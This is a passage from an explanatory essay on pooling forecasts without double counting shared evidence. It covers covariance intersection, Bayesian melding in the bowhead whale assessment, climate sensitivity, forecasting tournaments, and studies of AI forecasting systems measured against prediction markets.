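combined estimate = σ² × (ωx_A/σ_A² + (1 − ω)x_B/σ_B²).

If the estimates were independent, the correct formula would include both terms in full. Covariance intersection instead gives the terms weights that sum to one, so σ is never smaller than the true standard deviation, whatever the correlation, provided the teams have not understated their own errors.

For the teams that estimated $40 million and $60 million, an ω of one half gives $44 million with a standard deviation of $12.6 million. The true standard deviation of this combined estimate would be $8.9 million if the errors were independent and $12 million if they were perfectly correlated. Both are below $12.6 million, so the guarantee holds. But A's estimate alone had a standard deviation of only $10 million. For a single number, the ω that minimises σ always puts all the weight on the more accurate estimate,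 so the other estimate has no effect on the result.

Covariance intersection is more useful when teams estimate several quantities and have different strengths. Suppose A knows the number of attacks to within about 10 percent and the damage per attack to within 30 percent, and the reverse is true for B. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives both quantities to within about 13 percent. If the teams were independent, combining their estimates on that basis would have given 9.5 percent, so the variance from covariance intersection would be twice as large as necessary.

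For normal distributions, covariance intersection is equivalent to geometric pooling, so geometric pooling is its natural counterpart for an event that either happens or doesn't. It gives the three specialists a combined forecast of 9.2 percent, whatever the correlation between them. This statistically cautious method avoids overconfidence in their evidence, but it can badly understate a danger. If the specialists had worked independently, the correct forecast would have been 91 percent.

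### Learning the dependence from a record

A forecaster with many past outcomes can estimate the dependence instead of guarding against the worst case. In *Bayesian predictive synthesis*, which Kenichiro McAlinn and Mike West developed for time series, the forecaster treats each model's full probability distribution as data and fits a regression that links these distributions to the outcomes. The regression estimates each model's bias and how the models depend on one another, and its weights can change over time. McAlinn and West applied it to forecasts of US inflation, where a new outcome arrives every quarter. The method could also be used for monthly counts of ransomware attacks but, like the encompassing test, not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

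The partial information framework of Satopää, Jensen and colleagues lets researchers estimate overlap before anyone knows the answers, once the same people have answered several related questions. This is possible because the framework derives the relation to the outcome from the forecasts alone. In one application, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. Researchers could similarly ask a panel of AI experts dozens of questions about incidents and capabilities over the next few years, and measure how closely their answers correlate.

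This approach would assume that the experts are calibrated and that they share about as much information on catastrophes as on the ordinary questions. Both assumptions would be hard to check. The experts may share more information on catastrophes, since few people have private evidence about an unprecedented event. Also, when forecasters' information overlaps heavily, small errors in the estimated covariances can cause large errors in the weights. Satopää and colleagues limit this problem by restricting which covariance matrices they accept.

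### Judging the correlation for a one-off risk

For most AI risks, someone has to judge the correlation, and people can improve at this. In experiments reported in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), people who stated a correlation directly gave less variable answers than those who used indirect methods, and both training and experience with the variables helped. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging several people's judgements generally improved accuracy much more than averaging several methods used by one person. Judging how much two experts' errors have in common may be harder than these tasks, and judges from the same field may share a mistaken view of how independent its experts are.

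It is better to avoid having to estimate a correlation where possible. Lichtendahl and colleagues analyse experts who each have a private sample of cases and also share one. The ideal combination pools the private samples and counts the shared one once. If two analysts each base a forecast on 30 incidents and 20 of those are shared, a forecaster who can get the lists should make one estimate from all 40 distinct incidents. This works for any evidence that forecasters can separate into pieces.

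For the rest, the effective number of sources is the most practical tool, because it requires only one judgement and makes the effect of that judgement easy to see. Suppose a forecaster thinks the three specialists' evidence has a correlation of either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. The combined forecast is 24 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second, and the linear average of the two is 17 percent. For a single question, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests a fuller version of this approach, in which the person combining the forecasts builds a Bayesian model of what the experts might know. This model can also account for how closely the experts agree, since people with the same information tend to give similar answers.

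## Combining a model with a separate prior on its output

A forecaster who builds a bottom-up model often has beliefs about both its inputs and its output. The payments team has views about attempts, break-ins and outages, and its model turns these into a view about the annual risk. The base rate gives the team another view of the same risk. The team needs a single prior for the annual risk, so it has to reconcile the two views.

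Statisticians assessing a whale population developed *Bayesian melding*, a method for combining a model with a separate prior on its output. According to *Physical Statistics or Statistical Physics* (Chiu and Westveld, 2013), Adrian Raftery and colleagues proposed the first version, called Bayesian synthesis, in 1995, and Poole and Raftery published a revision in 2000.

### Melding on one risk

The team starts by stating each input as a distribution instead of a single number. Beta distributions are convenient for probabilities because their two parameters act like counts of imaginary past cases. Beta(12, 8), for example, resembles having seen an event happen 12 times and fail to happen 8 times, and its mean is 12/20, or 60 percent. Suppose the team chooses these priors for next year, with AI:

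| Step | Prior | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | Beta(12, 8) | 60% |
| The attackers gain control | Beta(6, 6) | 50% |
| The outage lasts more than a day | Beta(3, 3) | 50% |

It then draws a random value for each step, multiplies the three values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The distribution of these products is the *implied prior* on the risk. An implied prior usually has no simple formula, but with these inputs it is exactly Beta(3, 17). Its mean is 15 percent, and it puts 90 percent of the probability between about 4 and 30 percent.

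The team's direct prior comes from the 2 long outages in 100 country-years. If the team writes it as Beta(2, 98), the mean is 2 percent and the same kind of range is 0.4 to 4.7 percent. Melding pools the two priors geometrically, with weight w on the model:

pooled prior ∝ (implied prior)^w × (direct prior)^(1−w).

*Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) shows that logarithmic pooling of beta distributions gives another beta distribution, whose parameters are weighted averages of the original parameters.

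| Weight on the model | Pooled prior | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Beta(2.5, 57.5) | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | Beta(2.8, 33.2) | 7.8% |

Even with equal weights, the direct prior influences the result more than the model does. Averaging the log odds of 15 and 2 percent would give 5.7 percent, but the pooled distribution has a mean of 4.2 percent because the direct prior is much narrower. It is equivalent to 100 imaginary country-years of data, compared with 20 for the model.

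Next, the team carries the pooled prior back to the inputs. It goes through its random draws and multiplies the weight of each one by

(direct prior ÷ implied prior)^(1−w),

with both densities taken at the risk that the draw produced. One draw might be 60, 50 and 50 percent, which gives a risk of 15 percent, and another 40, 25 and 30 percent, which gives 3 percent. With w at 0.5, the second gets about 470 times as much weight as the first. After this reweighting, the chance of an attempt is 55 percent instead of 60, the chance that an attempt leads to control is 38 percent instead of 50, and the chance that control leads to a long outage is 20 percent instead of 50. The last step changes most because its prior was the vaguest.

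The team adds data only after pooling the priors, using Bayes' rule. It must use only data that neither prior already includes. If 20 more country-years pass without a long outage, the pooled prior of Beta(2.5, 57.5) becomes Beta(2.5, 77.5), with a mean of 3.1 percent. Entering the original 2 outages in 100 country-years instead would give 2.8 percent and count that record twice.

### The bowhead whales

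Communities in Alaska and Chukotka hunt the bowhead whales of the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas for subsistence, and the International Whaling Commission limits the catch. The limit for 1998 to 2002 was 280 landed whales in total. To set such limits, the commission's scientists estimate the *replacement yield*, the number of whales that hunters can take in a year without shrinking the population.

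The scientists had a model that calculated the present whale population by starting with the number before commercial whaling began in 1848, subtracting recorded catches and adding births. They also had direct information about recent numbers and growth, which gave them a second prior on the same quantities. The commission's Scientific Committee used an approximate form of Bayesian synthesis for its 1994 assessment and estimated a 95 percent chance that the replacement yield was above 104 whales. Givens (1995) confirmed this with the full method and found that reasonable changes to the distributions made little difference.

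Bayesian synthesis nevertheless had a logical flaw, because its results could change when analysts expressed the same quantities differently. Wolpert (1995) criticised it for this problem, known as *Borel's paradox*, in *Discussion of "Inference from a Deterministic Population Dynamics Model for Bowhead Whales"*.

The same problem arises in the payments example. Synthesis starts with separate priors on the inputs and the output, then keeps only the combinations in which the output equals what the model computes. In effect, this multiplies the implied prior by the direct prior, which gives Beta(4, 114), with a mean risk of 3.4 percent. If the team had stated its direct prior in terms of the average number of years between outages, 1/p, instead of the annual probability p, its beliefs would be the same, but synthesis would give Beta(6, 114), with a mean of 5.0 percent.

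This happens because a density measures probability per unit, so changing the unit changes the density. Going from probabilities to years multiplies each density by p². Multiplying two densities includes that factor twice, but converting back to probabilities removes it only once. Geometric pooling raises the factor to the power w for one prior and 1 − w for the other. These powers add up to one, so converting back removes the factor completely. Melding with equal weights therefore gives 4.2 percent whichever unit the team uses.

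The same change also deals with double counting. Synthesis multiplied the priors as if they were independent evidence, so any information used in both was counted twice, whereas pooling counts it once.

*Borel's paradox* matters beyond the whale dispute. *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems* (2024) seems to go too far in presenting it as a serious flaw in Bayesian inference about physical quantities in general, although not about discrete outcomes. Requiring two estimates of a risk to agree within a tenth of a percentage point is different information from requiring two waiting times to agree within a year. If analysts state which they mean, probability theory gives a definite answer. The whale scientists had no reason to prefer one version, so they needed a method that didn't depend on the choice.

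### Choosing the weight

Melding avoids the paradox but requires choosing the weight w. According to Carvalho and colleagues, Poole and Raftery set it to one half because the weights should reflect the reliability of whoever supplied each prior, and the same people had assessed both. Other analysts put nearly all the weight on the implied prior when their direct prior was flat, since a flat prior adds little information. Giving a flat prior substantial weight also discards information from the other prior. Chiu and Westveld illustrate melding with a student who times falling marbles and already knows that gravity accelerates objects by about 10 metres per second squared, give or take 1. If the other prior were flat, equal weights would widen that margin to 1.4.

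Carvalho and colleagues tried to estimate the weight from the whale data instead. Their estimate was about 0.4, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.9, so the data barely constrained it. In their simple population model, the choice of weight hardly mattered, because even weights of 0 and 1 gave very similar results. But in the more detailed model that the commission used, starting from a prior on the original population gave noticeably different answers from starting from one on recent numbers.

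Some of the scientists involved preferred to pick the better prior and drop the other. In simulations, starting from recent numbers gave smaller errors and less bias, and these scientists thought some of the 1994 priors had too little support to keep. Dropping one prior is a good option for AI forecasters too. If the reference class behind a base rate is a poor match, giving the base rate a weight of 0.2 is harder to defend than leaving it out.

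A prior can have a large influence even when its weight is low. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a geometric pool rules out any value that one of the priors rules out. If the payments team had assumed from history that the annual risk could not exceed 10 percent, giving that prior any weight above zero would rule out a pooled estimate of 15 percent. For a catastrophe without precedent, a direct prior should therefore give some probability to values that nobody would expect from history alone.

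### What melding can't detect

Geometric pooling counts shared data once because pooling before updating on the data gives the same result as pooling afterwards, a property that Carvalho and colleagues call *external Bayesianity*. But the calculation is the same when the data are not shared.

Suppose the payments team takes all its inputs for a model without AI from the incident reports. It writes the 40 attempts in 100 country-years as Beta(40, 60), the 10 break-ins in 40 attempts as Beta(10, 30), and the 2 long outages in 10 break-ins as Beta(2, 8). The implied prior is Beta(2, 98), the same as the direct prior. Pooling the two correctly gives Beta(2, 98) again, whatever the weight.

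Now suppose the direct prior comes from 100 country-years in five other, similar countries, which also had 2 long outages. The two priors are the same as before, so the pool still gives Beta(2, 98). But the team now has 4 outages in 200 country-years, so the right answer is Beta(4, 196). The mean is still 2 percent, but the standard deviation should be 1.0 percentage points instead of 1.4. The team can only tell the two cases apart by looking at where each prior came from.

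Estimating the weight from outcomes wouldn't settle this, because it would measure how well each prior fits the outcomes, not whether the priors share evidence. It also takes a lot of data. In one example from Carvalho and colleagues, four experts put the survival probability of a piece of equipment at 95, 80, 90 and 70 percent, and it then survived 9 of 10 trials. One version of the method gave the experts nearly equal weights, between 0.23 and 0.27.

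Melding also doesn't test whether both priors describe the same conditions. The team's implied prior was for a year with AI, while its direct prior came from years in which AI gave attackers little help. Pooling them cut the estimated risk from 15 to 4.2 percent and lowered the estimated chances of an attempt and of a break-in, although the record contains no evidence that the specialists had overestimated the effects of AI.

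Melding only the baseline would have been better. The model's mean without AI was 5 percent. If the team keeps Beta(40, 60) and Beta(10, 30) for the first two steps and represents the engineers' 50 percent as Beta(5, 5), the implied prior is Beta(5, 95). Pooling this with Beta(2, 98) at equal weights gives 3.5 percent. The specialists' estimates of the AI effects triple the risk, so the forecast with AI is 10.5 percent. The base rate has then influenced the engineers' estimate, which is the only disputed part of the baseline, and the specialists' evidence still counts in full.

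### Climate sensitivity

For decades, climate scientists have dealt with overlapping evidence about a single number, *climate sensitivity*, which is roughly how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that range in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence.

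The first resembles a bottom-up model. Researchers estimate six *feedbacks*, such as the way clouds change as the planet warms, and add them to get a total, λ. The sensitivity is the extra heat trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide divided by −λ. The other evidence comes from warming since the industrial era began and from ancient climates, especially the cooling at the height of the last ice age. The combination is approximately

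p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(historical record | λ) × p(ancient climates | λ).

Only the first term on the right is a distribution for λ, and it contains the prior. The other two terms are likelihoods. Multiplying three posterior distributions for climate sensitivity would count any prior they shared three times.

Sherwood and colleagues also avoided melding. They placed flat priors on the feedbacks and accepted the prior on sensitivity that followed from them. The result still depends on which quantity gets the flat prior. Suppose a doubling of CO2 traps 4 watts per square metre. Sensitivity is then 2 to 4 degrees if λ is between −2 and −1, and 4 to 8 degrees if λ is between −1 and −0.5. A flat prior on λ makes the lower sensitivity range twice as probable as the higher one, while a flat prior on sensitivity does the reverse. Sherwood and colleagues note that someone with real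 prior knowledge of the output can instead adjust the input priors until the implied prior matches it.

Multiplying the three terms assumes that they are independent. For example, learning exactly how much air pollution cooled the planet in the past would change how scientists interpret the historical record, but should not change how they interpret the ice age. To protect this assumption, Sherwood and colleagues used the knowledge behind each input's prior only for that input. This precaution is important for pollution because it would be circular to estimate its cooling effect by finding what would reproduce the observed warming, and then use that estimate to infer sensitivity from the same warming.

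Earlier studies had sometimes used the range of sensitivities in existing climate models as a prior. Sherwood and colleagues avoided relying on climate models for the size of the main feedbacks, partly because the models are not fully independent of the historical temperature record. They also left out of the main calculation *emergent constraints*, which are relationships between sensitivity and some observable feature of today's climate, and added them only in a separate test. These constraints would be easy to double count, since the process evidence already draws on observations of today's climate.

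Some overlap was unavoidable because scientists need climate models to interpret all three kinds of evidence. An error in the models could bias all three in the same direction, so Sherwood and colleagues compared their main result with a set of robustness tests.

| | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Outer limits under the tests | 2.3–4.5 °C | 2.0–5.7 °C |

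Across these tests, the outer limits of the 66 percent range are 2.2 degrees apart, compared with 1.3 in the main calculation. The tests therefore widened the range by at most 0.9 degrees. Dependence can't account for all of that increase, because the tests also tried different priors and allowed for other uncertainties. The conclusion that sensitivity is unlikely to be below 2 degrees is more secure, because each of the three kinds of evidence supports it separately.

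Later estimates have been either close to the main calculation or lower. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees. Nicholas Lewis (2022), in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence*, changed the statistical method and several inputs and got a median of 2.16 degrees, which is below the 66 percent range in every one of the robustness tests. Cooper and colleagues (2024) accounted for where the ice age had cooled the planet most, which the 2020 assessment had not attempted because it lacked reliable reconstructions. They got a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.5 degrees. These results suggest that researchers can treat overlap carefully and still disagree considerably about what each piece of evidence means.

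### Tuning and testing on the same data

Climate models are not fully independent of the temperature record because modellers know that record when they adjust their models. Many scientists hold that data used to tune a model can't also count as evidence for it. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued that, in Bayesian terms, using the same data to tune a model and to support it is entirely proper.

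In an invented example, a model of ransomware losses has one adjustable number, the growth rate, and ten values for it seem equally plausible. With one of these values, the model gives last year's losses a probability of 80 percent, and with the other nine it gives them zero, so the average over the ten is 8 percent. A rival model with nothing to adjust gives them 4 percent. A single use of the data therefore identifies the right growth rate and favours the adjustable model by a factor of two.

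Tuning the model first and then comparing its 80 percent with the rival's 4 percent would wrongly favour the adjustable model by a factor of 20, because the comparison ignores the nine values that failed.

Mathias Frisch replied in *Predictivism and Old Evidence* (2015) that successful predictions can still support a model more strongly than a fit to data its builders already had, including when the model has been tuned. The example is consistent with this. If the tuned model gives next year's losses a probability of 80 percent and the rival again gives 4 percent, the new losses favour the tuned model by the full factor of 20. The combined factor for both years is 40, as it would be if the modellers had waited and used both years at once. So Steele and Werndl are right that tuning doesn't disqualify data, though a correct prediction is often stronger evidence, as Frisch argues.

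In practice, it is hard to know how many alternatives failed. Modellers rarely list ten growth rates in advance, and they may try several kinds of model and keep the one that looks right. Without a record of these attempts, nobody can tell whether a good fit warrants a factor of 2 or 20. Steele and Werndl returned to the question in 2018 and considered statistical methods for choosing between models. Some of these penalise a model for each number its builders can adjust, and others test it on data that weren't used to fit it. Steele and Werndl concluded that a simple ban on double use is too crude under these methods as well.

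AI forecasters who fit models to past trends have the same problem with much shorter records. An analyst might fit steady growth and accelerating growth to the same six years of test scores and find that both match well. The match gives little reason to prefer either one, even if their forecasts differ by decades. If the analyst chooses steady growth and later raises its probability because it fits the trend, they have counted the six years twice.

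A model's adjustable numbers can also compensate for each other. A climate model with a high sensitivity can match past warming if it assumes that pollution cancelled much of the effect of greenhouse gases, but it will forecast more warming than a less sensitive model once the pollution clears. Similarly, a ransomware model with 50 criminal groups that succeed 4 percent of the time can reproduce the same past losses as one with 100 groups that succeed 2 percent of the time. If AI raises every group's success rate to 10 percent, the second model forecasts twice the losses of the first. We can't tell from past losses which model is right, but we could by counting the groups.

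## What forecasting experiments show about shared information and adjustments

Arithmetic can show how large an error from double counting could be. But to measure how often using a base rate or someone else's forecast helps or hurts real forecasters, researchers need questions that are answered soon, such as whether a minister will resign or a team will win.

### Teaching people to use base rates

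The Good Judgment Project tested whether people forecast world events better after a short course that included base rates. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, which had 199 questions, open for an average of 102 days. In the first year, 1,593 people were randomly assigned to probability training, scenario training or no training, and to different ways of working. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, to average estimates from models, polls and experts, to extend trends, and to watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and keep their probabilities consistent.

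Both courses helped, and probability training helped more. Among people who worked alone, it improved the average Brier score from 0.44 to 0.40 for forecasts made in a question's first week, and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last week. (These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as the other Brier scores in this section.)

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training for four years, comparing about 200 to 400 people each year. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent. This is a large improvement for less than an hour of teaching, but it is hard to say how much came from reference classes. In the first-year data, scenario training improved scores by 11 percent without teaching reference classes. Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, which may be why they found no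 advantage for probability training when Mellers and colleagues did.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used to explain a forecast. They ticked comparison classes, another name for reference classes, in 580 of 6,714 explanations. Those forecasts had an average standardised score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked no principle and 0.49 for untrained forecasters. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and better forecasters may use comparison classes more. Their choices also depended on circumstances. Forecasts explained by a "post-mortem" scored worst, at 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong.

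Training also added less when people could get the same help from teammates. In the second year, it improved the first-week scores of people working alone from 0.46 to 0.42, but teams scored 0.38 without training and 0.40 with it. Teammates may have supplied the base rates that training tells people to look up. This can't be the whole explanation, because training also helped teams in the middle weeks of a question.

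These experiments are good evidence for using a base rate once. The participants mostly started from news and their own knowledge of a country, not from a model built on the historical record, so their gains don't support adding a base rate to a forecast that already includes it.

### Asking people what others will say

In the first year, some of the people who worked alone could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, and they did better than those who couldn't. But averaging their forecasts would mean combining answers that had already influenced each other.

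Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, found a way to detect shared information without a record of past forecasts. They ask each person to give an estimate and to predict the average of everyone else's estimates. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, explains why this works.

Suppose a large panel of experts estimates the yearly losses from some kind of cyberattack. All of them have read a report that points to $100 million. Each also has some private evidence, and across the panel this evidence averages $150 million, which is the true figure. One expert's private evidence is thin and deserves a weight of only one fifth, so the average estimate is

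0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = $110 million.

Together the experts know enough to get the right answer, but their average stays close to the report because each expert gives it a weight of four fifths.

Now each expert predicts what the others will say. They know the others have read the report but have not seen the others' private evidence, and their best guess about that evidence is their own estimate. The average prediction is therefore

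0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = $102 million.

The experts' own estimates are $8 million higher than their predictions of each other's estimates, so the private evidence points upward. Someone who knew that private evidence had a weight of one fifth could recover the true figure by adding $40 million (8/0.2) to the average.

Usually nobody knows this weight. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the *minimal pivot*, adds the gap once and gives $118 million. Rilling's *neutral pivot* adds it twice and gives $126 million. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions, twice the gap is the most one can add to a large crowd's average without risking a larger expected error than the plain average. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) instead uses the predictions to give each person a separate weight.

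Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve experiments, each with 46 to 165 people. The table shows how much each method reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) compared with the plain average.

| Task | Minimal pivot | Separate weights | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone sees some private flips | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Biased coins, only some people see private flips | 16% | 21% | 27% |
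| Biased coins, the informed people all see the same extra flips | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Trivia, five levels of difficulty | 4–14% | 6–18% | 8–25% |
| College basketball games, two rounds | 1–2% | 1–3% | 1–3% |

The methods worked best when the experimenters had handed out private information. The gains almost vanished for basketball, the only task that involved forecasting real events. Fans read much the same coverage, so they may have little private information for the methods to recover. AI risk specialists are probably more like the basketball fans than like people who have each watched a different set of coin flips. Employees of one AI company who have all seen the same unpublished test results would be closer to the case in the third row, where the extra information is itself shared.

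Participants in the coin experiments also made an outside-view adjustment without being asked to. Their estimates were skewed toward 50 percent, and so were their predictions of each other's estimates. Palley and Soll suspect that some participants applied the base rate for ordinary, fair coins to coins that were often far from fair. Pivoting helped least for the most lopsided coins, where that base rate was most misleading. If AI experts all shade their estimates for the same mistaken reason, and expect each other to do so, the gap between their own estimates and their predictions of each other's may not reveal the mistake.

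### Adjustments with and without new information

Researchers can test adjustments directly with AI forecasting systems, because they can show a system an outside figure or hide it. The figure is usually the price on a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, which they built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. They tested it on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without a news search and with and without the market price. The market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096.

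| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No news search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| News search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Seeing the price helped both versions, and both then moved away from it. The version without a news search did worse than if it had repeated the price, while the version that could search the news did much better. The best overall system in an earlier ForecastBench study made the same mistake as the version without search, since it had access to the price and still scored only 0.109 on these questions.

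Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined ten runs of their system on 498 questions. The simple average scored 0.1140. When a language model reread the ten arguments and chose its own number without new evidence, the score worsened to 0.1168. When another version looked up facts to settle the disagreements, and changed the average only if it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125. These differences are small, but they agree with the results in the table.

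The system's forecasts also tended to be too cautious. Alur and colleagues describe language models giving 60 percent to events that warranted 85 percent, or never going above 95 percent because something unexpected might happen. Pushing the forecasts away from 50 percent improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Someone who moves such a forecast toward 50 percent because "surprises happen" is repeating an adjustment the language model has already made.

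### Averaging an AI forecast with a price it has seen

Alur and colleagues also used the 76 market questions to test what happens when a forecaster uses the same outside figure twice. Showing their system the market price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better). They then took a weighted average of that forecast and the same price. For each question, they used the weights that worked best on the other questions. The averaging worsened the score to 0.079.

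This is the closest these experiments come to testing double counting, and using the price a second time did not help. But the result is only weak evidence that it does harm. The fitted weight on the price was 0.14, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.58, and some of the loss may come from fitting the weights on so few questions.

A model can also give too little weight to a market price it has seen. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) showed market prices to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as part of a trading exercise. Gemini kept about half of its earlier disagreement with the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the price alone. The Brier score of an average of two forecasts is never worse than the average of their scores, so averaging the price in again, at any weight, would have improved Gemini's forecasts even though it had already seen the price.

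The two results fit the earlier rule for adding the missing part of a base rate. Even if we know that a forecaster has seen the outside figure, we don't know how much of it is missing from the forecast. For example, an expert who has read the history of cyberattacks may have used all of it or hardly any.

### Averaging an AI forecast with a price it has not seen

For their main experiment, Tao and colleagues took 150 questions from the markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, all due to close within two weeks. They recorded search results every two days while the questions were open, and removed any result that showed the market's price so that the models would not see it. Four language models then made forecasts from these records. When the researchers scored the forecasts, 144 of the questions had settled.

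| Last forecast before the event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The models' forecasts added nothing to the market's, even though the models had not copied it. They had read much the same public news as the traders, but less of it. The models did almost as well as the market on standard sports bets. Most of their shortfall came from questions on culture and other subjects, where they often lacked a fact that somebody else had. For one album, the search results projected first-week sales of at most 46,000, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99 percent. The album sold 61,000. The researchers also simulated betting on each model's side when it disagreed with the market. Selling at the next date lost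 between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, because prices tended to move further from the model's forecast.

A forecaster who hasn't seen an estimate may still have no evidence beyond what went into it. For example, two AI risk teams that never exchange drafts can rely on the same few reports, and the team that has read more of them may already know everything the other team knows.

Alur and colleagues got a more encouraging result on a different set of 1,610 questions from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology. Their system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. A forecast that is less accurate than the market's can therefore still improve on the market's when the two are averaged. The gain also implies that the system's forecast did not reflect all the information in the market price, whether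 or not the system had seen that price.

This result calls for caution partly because Alur and colleagues ran the test after the events, when a news search can reveal what happened. They estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results leaked later information, and calculated that this changed their ForecastBench score by less than 0.001. Tao and colleagues found far more leakage in the tools they tested. They repeated searches for 60 of their questions after the answers were known, using each search service's own date filter. Depending on the service, the results all but revealed the answers to between 43 and 92 percent of the questions. Gemini scored 0.080 with the service that leaked most, compared with 0.224 using search results recorded in advance.

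If a system's searches sometimes reveal the outcome, its forecasts will seem to contain information that the market price lacks. Alur and colleagues screened their searches more carefully than a date filter does, and they also tested their system on live questions without showing it market prices. On the 64 questions that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample is too small to tell them apart. Whether AI forecasts improve on an actively traded market probably depends on the system and the questions, and the cleanest test so far found no gain.

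### Errors that language models share

Tao and colleagues' four models came from four companies, but their average was no better than the best single model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a similar result on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Individual models' Brier scores, where higher is worse, were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's on the date each model's training data ended, and the score for the models' average was still about twice the market's.

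Correlated errors are a likely reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions that the models might have seen in training. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Error correlations between people in a crowd typically range from 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

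Some correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable for events that either happen or don't. If an event that deserved a 30 percent forecast occurs, every good forecaster will have been about 70 points too low. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that the models share 77 percent of their information, and the comparison with people is fair only if the people answered similarly unpredictable questions.

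Repeated runs of one system are even less independent. Averaging ten runs of Alur and colleagues' system improved the score only from 0.1182 to 0.1140, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.96 and makes the ten runs equivalent to 1.04 independent forecasts. SaferAI's five simulated specialists also come from a single language model, so this result is a reason to count them as little more than one expert.

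More accurate models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, design and size. That study did not test forecasting, but *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models also made highly correlated predictions in forecasts from the Metaculus AI Benchmark. The best combinations included models such as Grok 4 that were accurate but less like the others.

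The same thing happens with quantitative models. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected COVID-19 forecasts from many teams between 2020 and 2022. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining them improved accuracy by 34 percent, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would have improved it by 97 percent. The models fell into a few families, and correlations within a family were often above 0.95. This is perhaps the nearest parallel to AI risk models, because separate teams were turning much the same data into structured forecasts. However, the COVID-19 teams received new case counts every week, and AI risk modellers have no equivalent.

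### Whether neglect is the bigger problem

Someone could object that double counting is the rarer mistake. If most forecasters use base rates too little, telling them to be careful with base rates may make their forecasts worse.

There is good evidence that forecasters neglect base rates. Fewer than one in ten of their explanations cited a comparison class, even though they had just been trained to use them. Chang and colleagues also point to the American intelligence assessments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which expressed high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, 3 of 18 countries in the Middle East had such weapons, or 17 percent, and they found no sign that analysts had considered any such base rate. Going from 17 to 95 percent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 95. Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons would justify a higher starting point,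 but the analysts should still have asked whether their evidence was that strong.

AI systems also show signs of the opposite fault, adjusting too little. Alur and colleagues list sticking to an incorrect base rate as one reason separate runs of their system disagreed. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, Gemini kept its notes and previous forecast from one date to the next, and its forecasts changed only about three quarters as much as the market's. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, all four models' notes kept emphasizing softer inflation. The models lowered their forecasts of a rate rise while the market's went up, and the bank raised rates. The notes still slightly improved Gemini's scores overall, so the steadiness helped on balance, though it sometimes preserved a mistake.

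The objection holds for people who start with the details of a case, as the analysts on Iraq did. It is much weaker for someone reading a model such as SaferAI's, whose builders started from past attack rates.

### Why catastrophes could be different

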